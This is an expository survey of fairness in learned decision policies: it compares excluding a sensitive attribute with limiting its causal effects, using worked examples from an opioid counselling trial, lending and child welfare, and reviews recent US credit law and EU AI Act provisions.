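# Leaving out a sensitive attribute or constraining its causal effects: reward and group disparities in learned decision policies

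## How reward and disparity are measured for a decision policy

A learned decision policy is a rule, fitted to records of past decisions, that chooses an action for each new person, such as granting or refusing a loan. Designers fit the rule to maximize an average result, called the reward. Such a policy can disadvantage a group without anyone intending it, because the records reflect past treatment and because groups often differ in the measurements used as inputs. One remedy is to leave the sensitive attribute, such as ethnicity or sex, out of the inputs. Another is to limit the attribute's causal effect on decisions or results. Some researchers reject both and argue that designers should aim directly for the group results they want. Comparing these proposals requires measuring both a policy's reward and its disparity between groups, and disparity has several definitions that do not agree.

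### A weekly decision about counsellors' time

*Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes PowerED, a trial of a 12-week telephone program for patients at risk of harm from opioids. In one arm of the trial, a reinforcement-learning system (software that learns from the rewards that follow its actions) chose each patient's contact every week: an automated call of under five minutes, a recorded call of five to ten minutes, or a live twenty-minute call with a counsellor, whose time was scarce. The system based its choice on the pain and opioid use that the patient had reported for the previous week. The reward was seven minus the patient's score for opioid misuse, so less misuse meant more reward.

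Reduce the choice to two options and the notation is short. A is the action, with A = 1 for a live call and A = 0 for an automated one. R is the reward, Z the sensitive attribute, and X the other inputs, such as the pain score. A policy π gives each action a probability: π(1 | x, z) = 0.3 means that a patient with inputs x and attribute z has a 30 per cent chance of a live call that week. The value of the policy is its expected reward,

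V(π) = E[R], with actions chosen by π.

The expected reward of π is the average reward over many patients drawn at random from the population, with π choosing for each one. When decisions repeat, R is the sum of the weekly rewards, usually with later weeks discounted.

The unrestricted policy, often labeled "Full" in experiments, has the highest value among policies that can use every input, including Z. The unaware policy has the highest value among policies that do not receive Z. The reward loss of a fairness rule is the value of the unrestricted policy minus the value of the best policy that satisfies the rule. This loss cannot be negative, because restricting the set of policies cannot raise the highest value in it, but an estimate of the loss can be negative by chance.

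### Estimating value from past records

Old records show what happened under the old policy, so the value of a new policy is a counterfactual quantity. *Learning Optimal Fair Policies* (Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2018) contrasts this with online learning, where a team can run the new policy on new people and observe the results. There are two standard ways to estimate this value from existing records alone.

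Regression fits a model r̂(z, x, a) of the average reward that follows action a for people with attribute z and inputs x. It then averages the model's predictions over the actions that the new policy would choose. Bian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Double Fairness Policy Learning*, use this form, where i runs over the n people on record:

V̂(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₐ r̂(Zᵢ, Xᵢ, a) π(a | Xᵢ, Zᵢ).

Weighting needs no model of the reward. It takes the rewards that people really received and counts each one more or less heavily, according to how much likelier the recorded action is under the new policy than it was under the old one. With b(a | x, z) for the old policy's probability of action a,

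V̂(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ [π(Aᵢ | Xᵢ, Zᵢ) / b(Aᵢ | Xᵢ, Zᵢ)] Rᵢ.

Suppose ten patients have identical inputs and the old policy gave each a 20 per cent chance of a live call. Two received a call, with rewards of 5 and 7, and the other eight had an average reward of 4. A new policy would give such patients a live call half the time. Regression predicts a reward of 6 with a call and 4 without, so the estimated average reward under the new policy is 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 4 = 5. Weighting multiplies the two called patients' rewards by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and the others' by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The weighted rewards sum to 30 + 20 = 50, and dividing by ten also gives 5.

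The methods agree here because the example is simple. With many inputs, regression gives inaccurate estimates when its model of the reward is wrong. Weighting gives unstable estimates when the old policy rarely took the action being evaluated. Even in this example, two of the ten patients supply 30 of the 50 points. Both methods also need the records to include everything that influenced both the old decisions and the reward. If staff had given live calls to patients who sounded distressed but had not recorded the distress, live calls would look less useful than they are. Wang and colleagues point out that the counselling trial meets this condition because the system that made the decisions used only recorded information.

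### Causal graphs and counterfactuals

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. In the counselling case, arrows may run from Z to X, from X to A, and from Z, X and A to R. X is then a mediator, because the attribute Z affects X and X affects the decision A. An input that carries information about Z is a proxy for Z, whether or not Z causes it.

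The graph shows which variables affect which, and a structural causal model adds by how much. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) follows the computer scientist Judea Pearl in building such a model from three parts: background factors U, which no observed variable causes; the observed variables; and an equation for each observed variable that determines its value from its direct causes and U. Together, the values of U and the equations determine the values of all the observed variables.

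Take reported pain. Wang and colleagues cite research in which Hispanic Americans, despite greater sensitivity to pain, often reported fewer pain conditions. A toy equation of that shape is

X = U − 2Z,

where U is the pain that a patient feels, X is the score on the form, and Z = 1 marks the group that under-reports by two points. A patient with Z = 1 reports 4. What would the same patient have reported with Z = 0? Pearl's procedure has three steps.

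1. Infer U from the evidence (Pearl's term is abduction). Since 4 = U − 2, U is 6.
2. Switch Z from 1 to 0 and leave U alone (action).
3. Recompute X from the equation (prediction). X = 6 − 0 = 6.

X(z′) is the value X would take if Z were set to z′ and U were held fixed; here X(0) = 6. Another patient, with Z = 0, may also report 4, but that patient has U = 4 and X(1) = 2. The counterfactual therefore compares one person under two values of Z, not two people who share a score, a distinction that Kusner and colleagues stress. If the evidence does not determine U exactly, the first step gives a probability distribution over U instead of a single number.

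The answer depends on the equation, which data alone may not determine. Suppose felt pain U follows a bell curve centred on 6 with a standard deviation of 1. Then X = U − 2 and X = 10 − U both give the second group the same bell curve of reports, centred on 4, so a survey of scores could not distinguish the two equations. But for a patient in that group who reports 3, U and the counterfactual report are both 5 under the first equation and 7 under the second. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) excludes cases like the second equation by assuming that each variable rises with its own background factor in every group. This assumption is plausible for felt and reported pain.

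Switching Z also needs an interpretation when Z is an attribute such as race. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) observe in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* that an analyst has to specify what changing a person's race would involve. Some studies avoid this difficulty by changing only what a decision maker perceives, such as the name on a job application.

### Three fairness rules as formulas

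Unawareness requires that the attribute make no difference once the other inputs are fixed:

π(a | x, z) = π(a | x, z′) for all a, x, z and z′.

Bian and colleagues call this same condition "equal opportunity" when they apply it to actions. In most of the literature, that term means that people who truly qualify have the same chance of selection in every group, so a table's label alone doesn't reliably show which condition was measured.

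Counterfactual fairness requires that the person's chance of each action stay the same when Z changes and U does not. With A(z′) for the action under that change,

P(A(z′) = a | X = x, Z = z) = P(A(z) = a | X = x, Z = z) for all a and z′.

Kusner and colleagues defined counterfactual fairness for predictions, and Wang and colleagues extended it to policies. A policy can be unaware without being counterfactually fair, and the reverse is also possible. The policy "make a live call if X is at least 5" is unaware because it does not use Z. But it is not counterfactually fair, because the patient above, who reports 4, gets no live call but would have reported 6 and got one if Z were switched. The policy "make a live call if X + 2Z is at least 5" uses Z, so it is not unaware. But it is counterfactually fair, because X + 2Z equals U and switching Z does not change the decision.

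Path-specific fairness applies the same idea to chosen routes in the graph. The part of Z's effect that travels along a given set of routes is a path-specific effect. Let Π be the set of routes that someone has judged unfair, and let A(Π, z′) be the action that results when Z takes the value z′ along those routes only and keeps its real value along all others. For a yes-or-no action, the definition of Nilforoshan and colleagues becomes

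E[A(Π, z′) | W] = E[A | W] for all z′,

where W is some summary of what the policy could know about the person. If Π contains every route from Z to A, and W is the full information (X, Z), this is counterfactual fairness again.

Suppose the pain example has a second input, a dose score M = V + Z, where V is another background factor. The program's designers accept differences that arise through the dose but object to those that arise through under-reported pain. The policy makes a live call if X + M is at least 8.5. A patient with Z = 1, U = 6 and V = 2 has X = 4 and M = 3. The total is 7, so the patient gets an automated call. Switching Z to 0 along the pain route alone gives 6 + 3 = 9, enough for a live call, so the policy fails path-specific fairness for this patient. Switching Z along both routes gives 6 + 2 = 8, which is still too low for a live call. The decision therefore passes the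 test of counterfactual fairness, because the two effects have opposite signs and partly cancel. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, use the same arithmetic to construct fair decisions by inferring the background terms and then recomputing the inputs with the attribute at a baseline value along the unfair links.

Other versions work with population averages. Nabi and colleagues write the direct effect of the attribute on the action, with a mediator M in between, as

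E[A(z, M(z′))] − E[A(z′)],

and require it to be zero or to lie within a tolerance. The first term sets Z to z for the decision itself while M takes the value it would have had under z′. A zero average leaves room for the attribute to help some people and hurt others by the same amount.

### Three measures of disparity

The rules above are conditions that a policy meets or breaks. Experiments need a number for how far a policy falls short, and three are in use. For two groups, and with actions chosen by π, the action gap is the difference in how often the groups receive the favourable action:

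P(A = 1 | Z = 0) − P(A = 1 | Z = 1).

When it is zero the policy satisfies demographic parity, the usual name for equal rates. The outcome gap is the difference in average results:

E[R | Z = 0] − E[R | Z = 1].

Counterfactual discordance is the share of decisions that would change if the person's attribute were different. Wang and colleagues compute it over N people and T decisions each, and take the worst pair of attribute values:

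max over z, z′ of (1/NT) Σᵢ Σₜ 1{Aᵢₜ(z′) ≠ Aᵢₜ(z)},

where 1{…} counts 1 if the two actions differ and 0 if they do not. The result runs from 0, when no decision depends on the attribute, to 1, when all of them do.

A small example shows how the three differ. Suppose the groups are equal in size, half of each group has severe pain and the other half mild pain, and Z has no effect on pain. Let R = 4 − Z + A, so the second group starts one point lower and a live call adds one point for anyone.

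| Policy | Value | Action gap | Outcome gap | Discordance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live calls for everyone | 4.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Live calls for severe cases in group 1 and mild cases in group 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Live calls for group 1 only | 4 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Calling everyone has perfect scores for actions and discordance but leaves the whole outcome gap in place. Calling only group 1 closes the outcome gap but has the worst possible scores on the other two measures. The policy in the middle row makes as many live calls as the one below it and earns the same value. It calls both groups at equal rates, but every decision would change if the patient's group changed. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this weakness of group rates with a university that could equalize the admission of women and men by admitting only the women who had faced the fewest barriers.

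If the background factors have the same distribution in both groups, a one-off policy with zero discordance also has a zero action gap, because its decisions vary only with those factors. This guarantee no longer holds if something else, such as a patient's home region, influences both the attribute and the background factors. Even when it holds, it does not guarantee equal outcomes, because the same action can benefit one group more than another.

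Fitted policies can also score well on one kind of fairness and badly on the other. Bian and colleagues distinguish the reward that the decision maker maximizes from the outcome used to judge fairness; for an insurer, these might be revenue and customers' welfare. On Belgian motor insurance records, with premiums that they generated from a risk model, a method that minimized only action unfairness between the sexes scored 0.00 for action unfairness and 0.40 for outcome unfairness. A method that minimized only outcome unfairness lowered the outcome score to 0.06. On records from an entrepreneurship course, the outcome-only method scored 0.02 for outcomes and 0.32 for actions. These scores are average squared differences between a man and a woman with the same X, not the action and outcome gaps described above. An unaware policy therefore always scores zero for actions, even if X is such a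 close proxy for sex that one sex receives nearly all the favourable decisions.

Papers in this field often report only one of the three measures. For the counselling trial, both Wang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues give discordance and value in their main tables, but not the action gap or the outcome gap. "Disparity reduction" in those tables means that fewer decisions depend on the attribute. In the insurance table, it means that men and women with the same recorded characteristics fare more alike. Neither figure measures whether the groups became closer overall.

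Discordance is also harder to measure because nobody observes the second action in each pair. Action gaps can be computed from the inputs and the policy, and outcome gaps require the same kind of estimate as value, but discordance requires a causal model. Wang and colleagues trained a generative model to supply the missing actions in the trial data. Zhang and colleagues took them from the same estimation procedure that their own fair policy relies on, and they acknowledge that the reported discordance is only as accurate as that procedure. The two papers report discordance of 0.10 and 0.17 for the unaware policy in the same trial, with education as the attribute.

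## The case for leaving the attribute out

An unaware policy is simple to build. The designer keeps the existing learning method and searches only among policies of the form π(a | x), which do not use Z. Bian and colleagues count this as the form of action fairness that compares people with the same X. They call the goal straightforward because a designer controls the actions. Equal results are harder to achieve because they also depend on what happens to people after the decision.

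### Arguments for the rule

Unawareness needs no causal model, because its rule refers only to recorded inputs. Counterfactual fairness does need one, so a designer has to choose between equations that fit the records equally well, like the two in the pain example.

A rule that leaves out Z is also easy to check, because an auditor can read the list of inputs and confirm that Z is not on it. Counterfactual discordance can't be checked this directly because it has to be estimated.

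Another argument for leaving the attribute out is that people with equal X receive equal treatment. Bian and colleagues imagine an applicant, Nancy, who scored 59 on an admissions test and would have scored 50 had she been a man. Counterfactual fairness requires her chance of admission to be the same in both cases. If the nine-point difference held for everyone, a college could satisfy this rule by admitting women who score at least 59 and men who score at least 50. It would then reject a woman who scored 55 and admit a man with the same score, whereas an unaware policy would give them the same chance. The college could hardly justify this difference to the woman without first defending its causal model.

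The rule also resembles the duty in US law to avoid disparate treatment, which means treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic. A policy that never receives Z cannot openly use it to treat two people differently. US law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact, which means applying a neutral-looking practice that burdens one group more heavily without adequate justification. Inspecting the policy's inputs will not show whether it has a disparate impact.

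### Keeping the attribute in the training data

Removing Z from the policy's inputs does not require deleting it from the records, and deleting it can do harm. Let r(z, x, a) be the average reward that follows action a for people with attribute z and inputs x. The value of an unaware policy is

V(π) = E[Σₐ π(a | X) r̄(X, a)], where r̄(x, a) = Σ_z P(Z = z | X = x) r(z, x, a).

The quantity r̄(x, a) is the average reward of action a among everyone with inputs x, so each group is weighted by its share of those people. For each x, the best unaware policy chooses the action with the highest r̄. A designer can use Z to estimate r̄, and the resulting policy will still need only X.

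Suppose 200 patients have the same X, 100 from each group. In group 0 the reward averages 5 with a live call and 4 without; in group 1 it averages 3 with a call and 2 without. A call therefore adds one point in both groups. The old staff favoured group 1, calling 80 of its patients and only 20 from group 0. An analyst who has deleted Z sees an average reward of (80 × 3 + 20 × 5)/100 = 3.4 for the 100 called patients and (20 × 2 + 80 × 4)/100 = 3.6 for the 100 uncalled patients. Calls appear harmful, so the fitted policy makes none. An analyst who has kept Z computes r̄ = 4 with a call and 3 without, and the resulting policy, which also ignores Z when choosing whom to call, calls all 200.

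The error arises because Z influenced both the old decisions and the reward. Deleting the attribute from the records does not cause this error if past decision makers never saw or guessed it, but loan officers and clinicians who met people face to face usually saw it.

### Proxies

An excluded attribute can still affect decisions, because the weights P(Z = z | X = x) in the formula for r̄ change with any input that carries information about Z.

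Suppose a lender's applicants are alike in income and debts, and half belong to each group. In the lender's records, a loan earns 10 on average from group 0 and loses 5 on average from group 1; a refusal earns nothing. Without further inputs, the lender expects (10 − 5)/2 = 2.5 from each loan and lends to everyone. The lender then adds postcode as an input, which does not itself affect repayment. Half the applicants live in the north, where 80 per cent belong to group 1, and half in the south, where 20 per cent do. The expected reward from a loan is 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 10 = −2 in the north and 0.2 × (−5) + 0.8 × 10 = 7 in the south. The best unaware policy therefore lends to the south and refuses the north, including northern applicants from group 0, who are refused because most of their neighbours belong to group 1. It turns away 80 per cent of group 1 and 20 per cent of group 0, an action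 gap of 0.6, although it treats any two people with the same X identically.

Proxies of this kind are common. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) gives location as an example. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) adds names on a CV, which can reveal gender by themselves, and browsing histories, which can reveal it through combinations of visits. It calls unawareness ineffective for this reason. *SOMtime the World Ain't Fair* (2026) also treats the reconstruction of withheld attributes as well documented, and describes the usual test, which is to train a separate classifier, called a probe, to predict Z from what remains. A probe that does no better than guessing is reassuring, though a more capable probe might still succeed.

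Sensitive attributes are especially hard to remove from free text. Adam and colleagues (2022), in *Write It Like You See It*, removed explicit indicators of race from clinical notes and trained models to identify each patient's self-reported race from the remaining text. The models succeeded, but human experts could not accurately identify race from the same notes. This weakens the argument that anyone can check unawareness by inspection. An auditor can confirm that a table has no race column, but cannot confirm by reading a redacted note that a model could no longer infer race from it.

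Defenders of the rule have a good partial reply. An input is not harmful merely because it correlates with Z. If loans to both groups had earned 4, the postcode would have made no difference, because every weighted average of 4 and 4 is 4. An input stands in for the attribute only where the attribute still predicts reward after the other inputs are fixed. Income, for example, may differ between groups but affect the policy only because it predicts repayment. However, the reply depends on accurate records. If a lender pursued late payers more aggressively in one group, the recorded rewards would differ even between equally reliable borrowers, and the postcode would again make a difference.

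A designer can also remove the proxies. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) uses the term suppression for removing both the attribute and the inputs that correlate strongly with it. The same paper describes a test for disparate impact that compares the groups' rates of favourable decisions and flags a ratio of 0.8 or less. In the loan example, the ratio is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 with the postcode and 1 without it. Dropping the postcode lowers the average reward per applicant from 3.5 to 2.5. The reward falls further when a removed input has predictive power of its own, and removing inputs may achieve little when the information about Z is spread thinly over hundreds of them.

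Probing and suppression both require someone to have data on Z. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) therefore lets the people who check a model use demographic data, or estimates of it, but withholds that data from the model that makes the predictions. The checkers use the data offline to test for proxies and to train an auxiliary model called an adjuster. The paper's experiments use synthetic data and two public datasets, Adult and Folktables ACS Income, so they do not show how the method performs in a working lender's system.

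Using estimates of Z in place of Z can hide a disparity between groups. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves by counterexample that decisions can be independent of the best guess at a person's attribute and still depend on the true attribute. For example, group 1 might make up 90, 60, 40 and 10 per cent of residents in four neighbourhoods of 100 people each. The best guess then assigns everyone in the first two neighbourhoods to group 1 and everyone in the other two to group 0. A policy that favours the 60 and 10 per cent neighbourhoods favours half of each guessed group, so an audit based on the guesses finds no gap. But the policy actually favours 70 of the 200 people in group 1 and 130 of the 200 in group 0.

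### When the same inputs indicate different things

An unaware policy can be wrong about a group even without proxies. If r(z, x, a) differs between groups for the same x, the average r̄ is too high for one group and too low for the other. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* makes the general point that group membership can carry useful information, which a model loses when designers exclude the attribute.

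Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, give the best-known example. COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. In records from Broward County, Florida, women reoffended less often than men with the same score. Among defendants who scored seven, the rate was below 50 per cent for women and above 60 per cent for men, and women with a seven reoffended about as often as men with a five. A judge who detains everyone with a score of seven or more therefore detains some women who are no more likely to reoffend than men the judge releases. Women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal records, and a score that ignores sex cannot reflect this difference.

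Lending models that exclude race and gender can hurt one group and help another. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) audited about 80,000 personal loans from a large US fintech platform whose underwriting models exclude both attributes. It compared profits across groups, since a lender who holds every group to the same standard should earn similar profits from each. Lower profits from one group suggest that its members received more generous terms. Loans to men and to Black borrowers earned less than loans to others. The paper traces these differences to a model that overestimated women's risk and underestimated Black borrowers' risk. Adding gender and race to the model would correct both errors, which would help women but make credit harder to get or more expensive for Black applicants. Adding an attribute to protect a disadvantaged group can therefore hurt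 that group, so the likely effect should be checked first.

One answer to this objection is to find better inputs. If women with a given record reoffend less because of circumstances that the score leaves out, measuring those circumstances would narrow the difference without using sex as an input. But the missing inputs may be expensive to collect, and some may be close proxies for sex.

The other answer is to accept the error. A sex-specific score would release a woman and detain a man with identical records, and the man could fairly complain that he was held for the conduct of other men. A woman detained under a score that omits sex can complain that she poses less risk than the men released below the threshold. More data on reoffending would not decide between these complaints, because one rests on equal treatment of equal records and the other on equal treatment of equal risk. A policy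 cannot provide both when the same record implies different risks for men and women.

### How much changes when the attribute goes

In medicine, the two principles may seldom conflict. *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity in Estimating Disease Risk* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2024) examines clinically recommended models that use race to predict cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and lung cancer. It compares them with race-blind versions, which average each prediction over race much as r̄ averages over Z, using data on US adults from a national health survey and a lung-screening trial. The race-blind predictions were substantially inaccurate for some racial groups, but for each disease at least 95 per cent of people received the same decision from both versions.

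The people whose decisions did change were little affected, on average, because their risks were near the threshold. Suppose screening is worthwhile for anyone with a risk above 2 per cent. Leaving out race might lower one patient's estimate from 6 to 4 per cent, which doesn't change the decision, and another's from 2.1 to 1.9 per cent, which cancels a screening whose benefit barely exceeded its cost. The study's calculation assumes that the race-aware models are accurate and that screening costs the same for everyone. The study also found that race could matter more when a clinic has to ration a treatment, since a patient whose risk is well above the threshold may then be denied it.

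Kelley, Ovchinnikov and Hardoon, in *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias*, found a larger effect on disparity. They used a large public dataset from a global fintech lender to simulate three legal regimes for non-mortgage loans. The lender could collect gender and use it in the model, could collect it but not use it as an input, or was prohibited from collecting it. Barring the use of gender substantially increased discrimination and slightly reduced profit. With machine-learning models, much of the damage came from how removing gender changed other steps in model building, such as which inputs were constructed and selected.

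Their design distinguishes lenders who hold gender data but keep them out of the final model from lenders who may not collect the data at all, though the word "unaware" tends to cover both. Lenders who hold the data can still rebalance the training sample between men and women, or choose the model's settings with both groups in mind, and the team found that such steps reduced discrimination. Lenders who may not collect the data can do neither directly. Ovchinnikov (2022), in *Anti-discrimination Laws, AI and Gender Bias in Fintech Lending*, concludes that responsibly collected data on protected attributes belong in algorithmic decision making. According to Smith School of Business' *AI Bias When Antidiscrimination Laws Turn Sour*, the team demands at minimum that firms be able to use such data to assess their models, with accountability for any resulting damage.

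In both the medical and the lending study, removing the attribute did little harm on average. But we can't infer much about any one group from that average. A lender's total profit can barely change while more of its errors fall on women, and a clinic's total benefit can hold steady while predictions for one ethnic group become badly inaccurate.

### US credit law: no use in decisions, and a narrower duty to look at effects

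The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, expanded in 1976, prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, among other grounds. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements it through Regulation B, which it amended in April 2026. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) comes close to a legal definition of unawareness. A statistically sound credit-scoring system may use age as a variable, provided that it does not count an elderly applicant's age against them, but it may not use any other prohibited characteristic.

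Lenders therefore cannot use race or sex when making a credit decision. Previously, lenders who wanted to help an underserved group could run a special purpose credit program that required participants to share a characteristic such as race. The CFPB's amendments bar for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex in this way.

The rules are less clear about training. The amended provisions do not separately address a lender who uses sex to fit a model and then runs the model without it. They do bar lenders from considering, when evaluating creditworthiness, information that the regulation lets them hold only for a self-test, meaning a check of their own compliance. Some commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders could keep estimating applicants' demographics for such checks, but it declined, saying that useful guidance would be too detailed for a regulation. A cautious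 lender will read this as leaving room for testing but not as permission to train on the attribute.

The larger change removed the "effects test" that Regulation B had recognized since 1977. Under this test for disparate impact, a practice that looked neutral but fell disproportionately on a protected group could be unlawful, unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well by less disparate means. In April 2025 President Trump issued Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. According to the ABA Banking Journal, executive orders that year also directed agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of rules that impose it. The CFPB proposed to drop the effects test in November 2025 and received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. It adopted the change as proposed, and Regulation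 B now states that the Act does not provide for the test.

The CFPB's main argument is that the Act has no language about the effects of a practice, unlike the employment and housing statutes under which the Supreme Court has allowed claims based on effects. The agency also argues, as a defender of unawareness might, that lenders who fear liability for unequal results will start to consider race and sex when they design their policies, which the Act was meant to prevent. Opponents answered that intent is especially hard to prove when an automated model makes the decision. The CFPB replied that neutral criteria remain unlawful if a lender designs or applies them as proxies, intending to advantage or disadvantage a group.

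That exception gives little protection against proxies that a learning method finds on its own. In the loan example, the lender adds a postcode because it improves predictions, with no intent to disadvantage either group. Under the effects test, a rejected applicant could have challenged the postcode, and the lender would have had to defend it. Under the new text, the applicant would need evidence of intent, and an 80 per cent refusal rate for one group might not qualify. The CFPB left the courts to decide what evidence is enough.

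The amended rule took effect on 21 July 2026, and lenders have to follow it unless a court sets it aside. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organizations sued in May to overturn it, without seeking a preliminary injunction, and that written arguments are scheduled through 12 January 2027. Lenders can still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, and under some state laws.

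### EU law: sensitive data for correcting bias

The European Union, by contrast, has permitted more organizations to process sensitive attributes to find and correct bias. EU data-protection law generally prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion and health but not sex or age. Article 10(5) of the AI Act of 2024 made an exception for the providers of high-risk AI systems, a class that includes most systems for scoring people's creditworthiness. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 2026, restates the exception in a new Article 4a and extends it to the organizations that use high-risk systems and to the providers and users of other AI systems and models.

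An organization may process the data only if doing so is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not suffice. It must pseudonymize the data, restrict and document access, and keep the data from other parties. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.

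Article 4a can therefore cover the use of ethnicity during development, for instance to test a model for proxies or to adjust its training so that errors fall more evenly across groups. It does not give general permission to train on ethnicity to improve accuracy. It also does not suit a policy that needs each applicant's ethnicity at decision time, as some causal methods may, because it permits using the data to correct bias and requires deleting them afterwards, while such a policy would have to keep collecting them.

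Article 4a also permits the newly covered organizations to look for bias but expressly does not oblige them to. Providers of high-risk systems do have a duty to examine their data for bias, but the 2026 regulation postponed it. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the duty will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety legislation.

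## The case for limiting causal paths from attribute to decision

An unaware policy may use any input except the sensitive attribute, regardless of why that input differs between groups. Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, argue that the reason matters because discrimination is an effect of the attribute that reaches the decision through an unacceptable causal path. In their view, a fair system blocks those paths and leaves the others open.

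At a construction agency, an applicant's sex might affect the hiring decision directly, through the number of children they have, or through their score on a strength test. Nabi and Shpitser object to the first two paths but accept the one through the test because the work requires strength. The same test would be inappropriate for hiring an accountant.

Deleting inputs cannot separate these routes. Leaving out sex removes the direct effect, as *Learning Individually Fair Classifier with Path-Specific Causal-Effect Constraint* (2020) notes, but the number of children remains an input. If the agency deletes that too, the test score may still be lower for mothers who had less time to train. Deleting the score would close the route through children, but it would also leave the agency with no information about applicants' strength.

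Comparing the groups' selection rates does not separate the causal paths either. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, recount the standard example, a study of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44 per cent of male applicants and 35 per cent of female applicants, but the rates within departments were roughly equal. Women had applied more often to the most competitive departments. Chiappa and Gillam consider it fair for sex to affect admission through choice of department.

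A policy can also discriminate against a group without selecting it less often. In Nabi and Shpitser's constructed example, the sensitive attribute is a past conviction, and 99 per cent of men and 1 per cent of women have one. The employer hires 5.95 per cent of people with a conviction and 5.15 per cent of people without one. But it hires 6 per cent of men with a conviction and 20 per cent of men without, and 1 per cent of women with a conviction and 5 per cent of women without. The overall rates hide the employer's preference for people without convictions because it also prefers men, who have most of the convictions. If convictions were assigned at random, the employer would hire 3.5 per cent of people with a conviction and 12.5 per cent of people without one.

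### Permitted and forbidden routes at a child-welfare hotline

Nabi and colleagues extend this view from predictions to policies. Their main example is a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect, where screeners decide after each call whether to send a caseworker. Z is race, and A = 1 means a visit. The other inputs X consist of mediators M, which race affects, and background characteristics C, which it doesn't affect. M might include a family's record of drug use or imprisonment. The reward R combines whether the authorities separate the child from the family and whether the child later needs hospital treatment.

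| Route | Judgement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Z → A | Forbidden | Families with the same records would face different chances of a visit |
| Z → M → A | Permitted for some M | The mediator helps to predict abuse |
| Z → separation | Forbidden | Race would affect whether a family stays together |
| Z → A → separation | Forbidden | Race would have the same effect by way of the screener's decision |

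Nabi and colleagues offer these judgements as an illustration and do not defend them. Their method works with any set of forbidden causal paths whose effects an analyst can estimate from the records.

### Measuring the forbidden effects

The method limits two quantities. The forbidden effect on the action is the average direct effect defined in the first section. The forbidden effect on the reward has the same form:

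E[R(z, M(z′))] − E[R(z′)].

Both exclude whatever travels through M. If the records include every common cause of these variables, the effect on the action equals

Σ over c and m of {E[A | z, m, c] − E[A | z′, m, c]} p(m | z′, c) p(c).

This compares the groups at equal values of C and M, and averages the differences using the mediators of group z′.

Some effects cannot be identified even with complete records, as *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (Nabi and Benkeser, 2024) explains. Suppose the agency forbids Z → M → A but permits Z → M → L → A, where L is another mediator. M would have to take its value under z along the path to A and its value under z′ along the path to L, but no family is ever in both states. The agency then has to judge the two paths together or make further assumptions.

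Nabi and colleagues estimate the effects by weighting. For the action, the estimate is

(1/n) Σᵢ { [1(Zᵢ = z) / p(z | Cᵢ)] × [p(Mᵢ | z′, Cᵢ) / p(Mᵢ | z, Cᵢ)] − 1(Zᵢ = z′) / p(z′ | Cᵢ) } Aᵢ,

and replacing Aᵢ with Rᵢ gives the estimate for the reward. The ratio of mediator probabilities makes group z resemble group z′ in its mediators.

Suppose each of two groups has 100 families, and the only mediator is whether a family has an earlier report on file. In group 0, staff visit 8 of the 80 families without an earlier report and 10 of the 20 with one. In group 1, they visit 8 of the 40 without and 36 of the 60 with. The visit rates are 18 and 44 per cent. To estimate group 1's rate if earlier reports were as common there as in group 0, the analyst multiplies the 8 visits by 0.8/0.4 = 2 and the 36 visits by 0.2/0.6 = 1/3, for a total of 28 visits. The direct effect therefore accounts for 28 −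 18 = 10 of the 26 percentage points between the groups. The other 16 points come through earlier reports, a causal path that the agency may permit.

### The nearest fair world

The next step is to find what Nabi and Shpitser call a "fair world". This is the distribution p* that stays as close as possible to the recorded distribution p while keeping each forbidden effect at zero or within a tolerance. Closeness here means a small Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

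D(p‖q) = Σ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)],

where v runs over all combinations of the variables. The divergence is zero when q equals p, and it grows as q makes the recorded cases less likely. With a finite set of records, the analyst chooses the parameters that make the records most likely among those that respect the limits.

For a single decision, the distribution is a product of five models:

p(c) × p(z | c) × p(m | z, c) × p(a | c, z, m) × p(r | c, z, m, a).

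Nabi and colleagues constrain only the models of Z and M, the ones the weighting formula uses. They do not constrain the model of the action because the designer will replace it and wants every policy to remain available. They do not constrain the model of the reward because the agency does not control what happens to a child after a decision, and a policy suited to a world with different consequences might serve real children badly.

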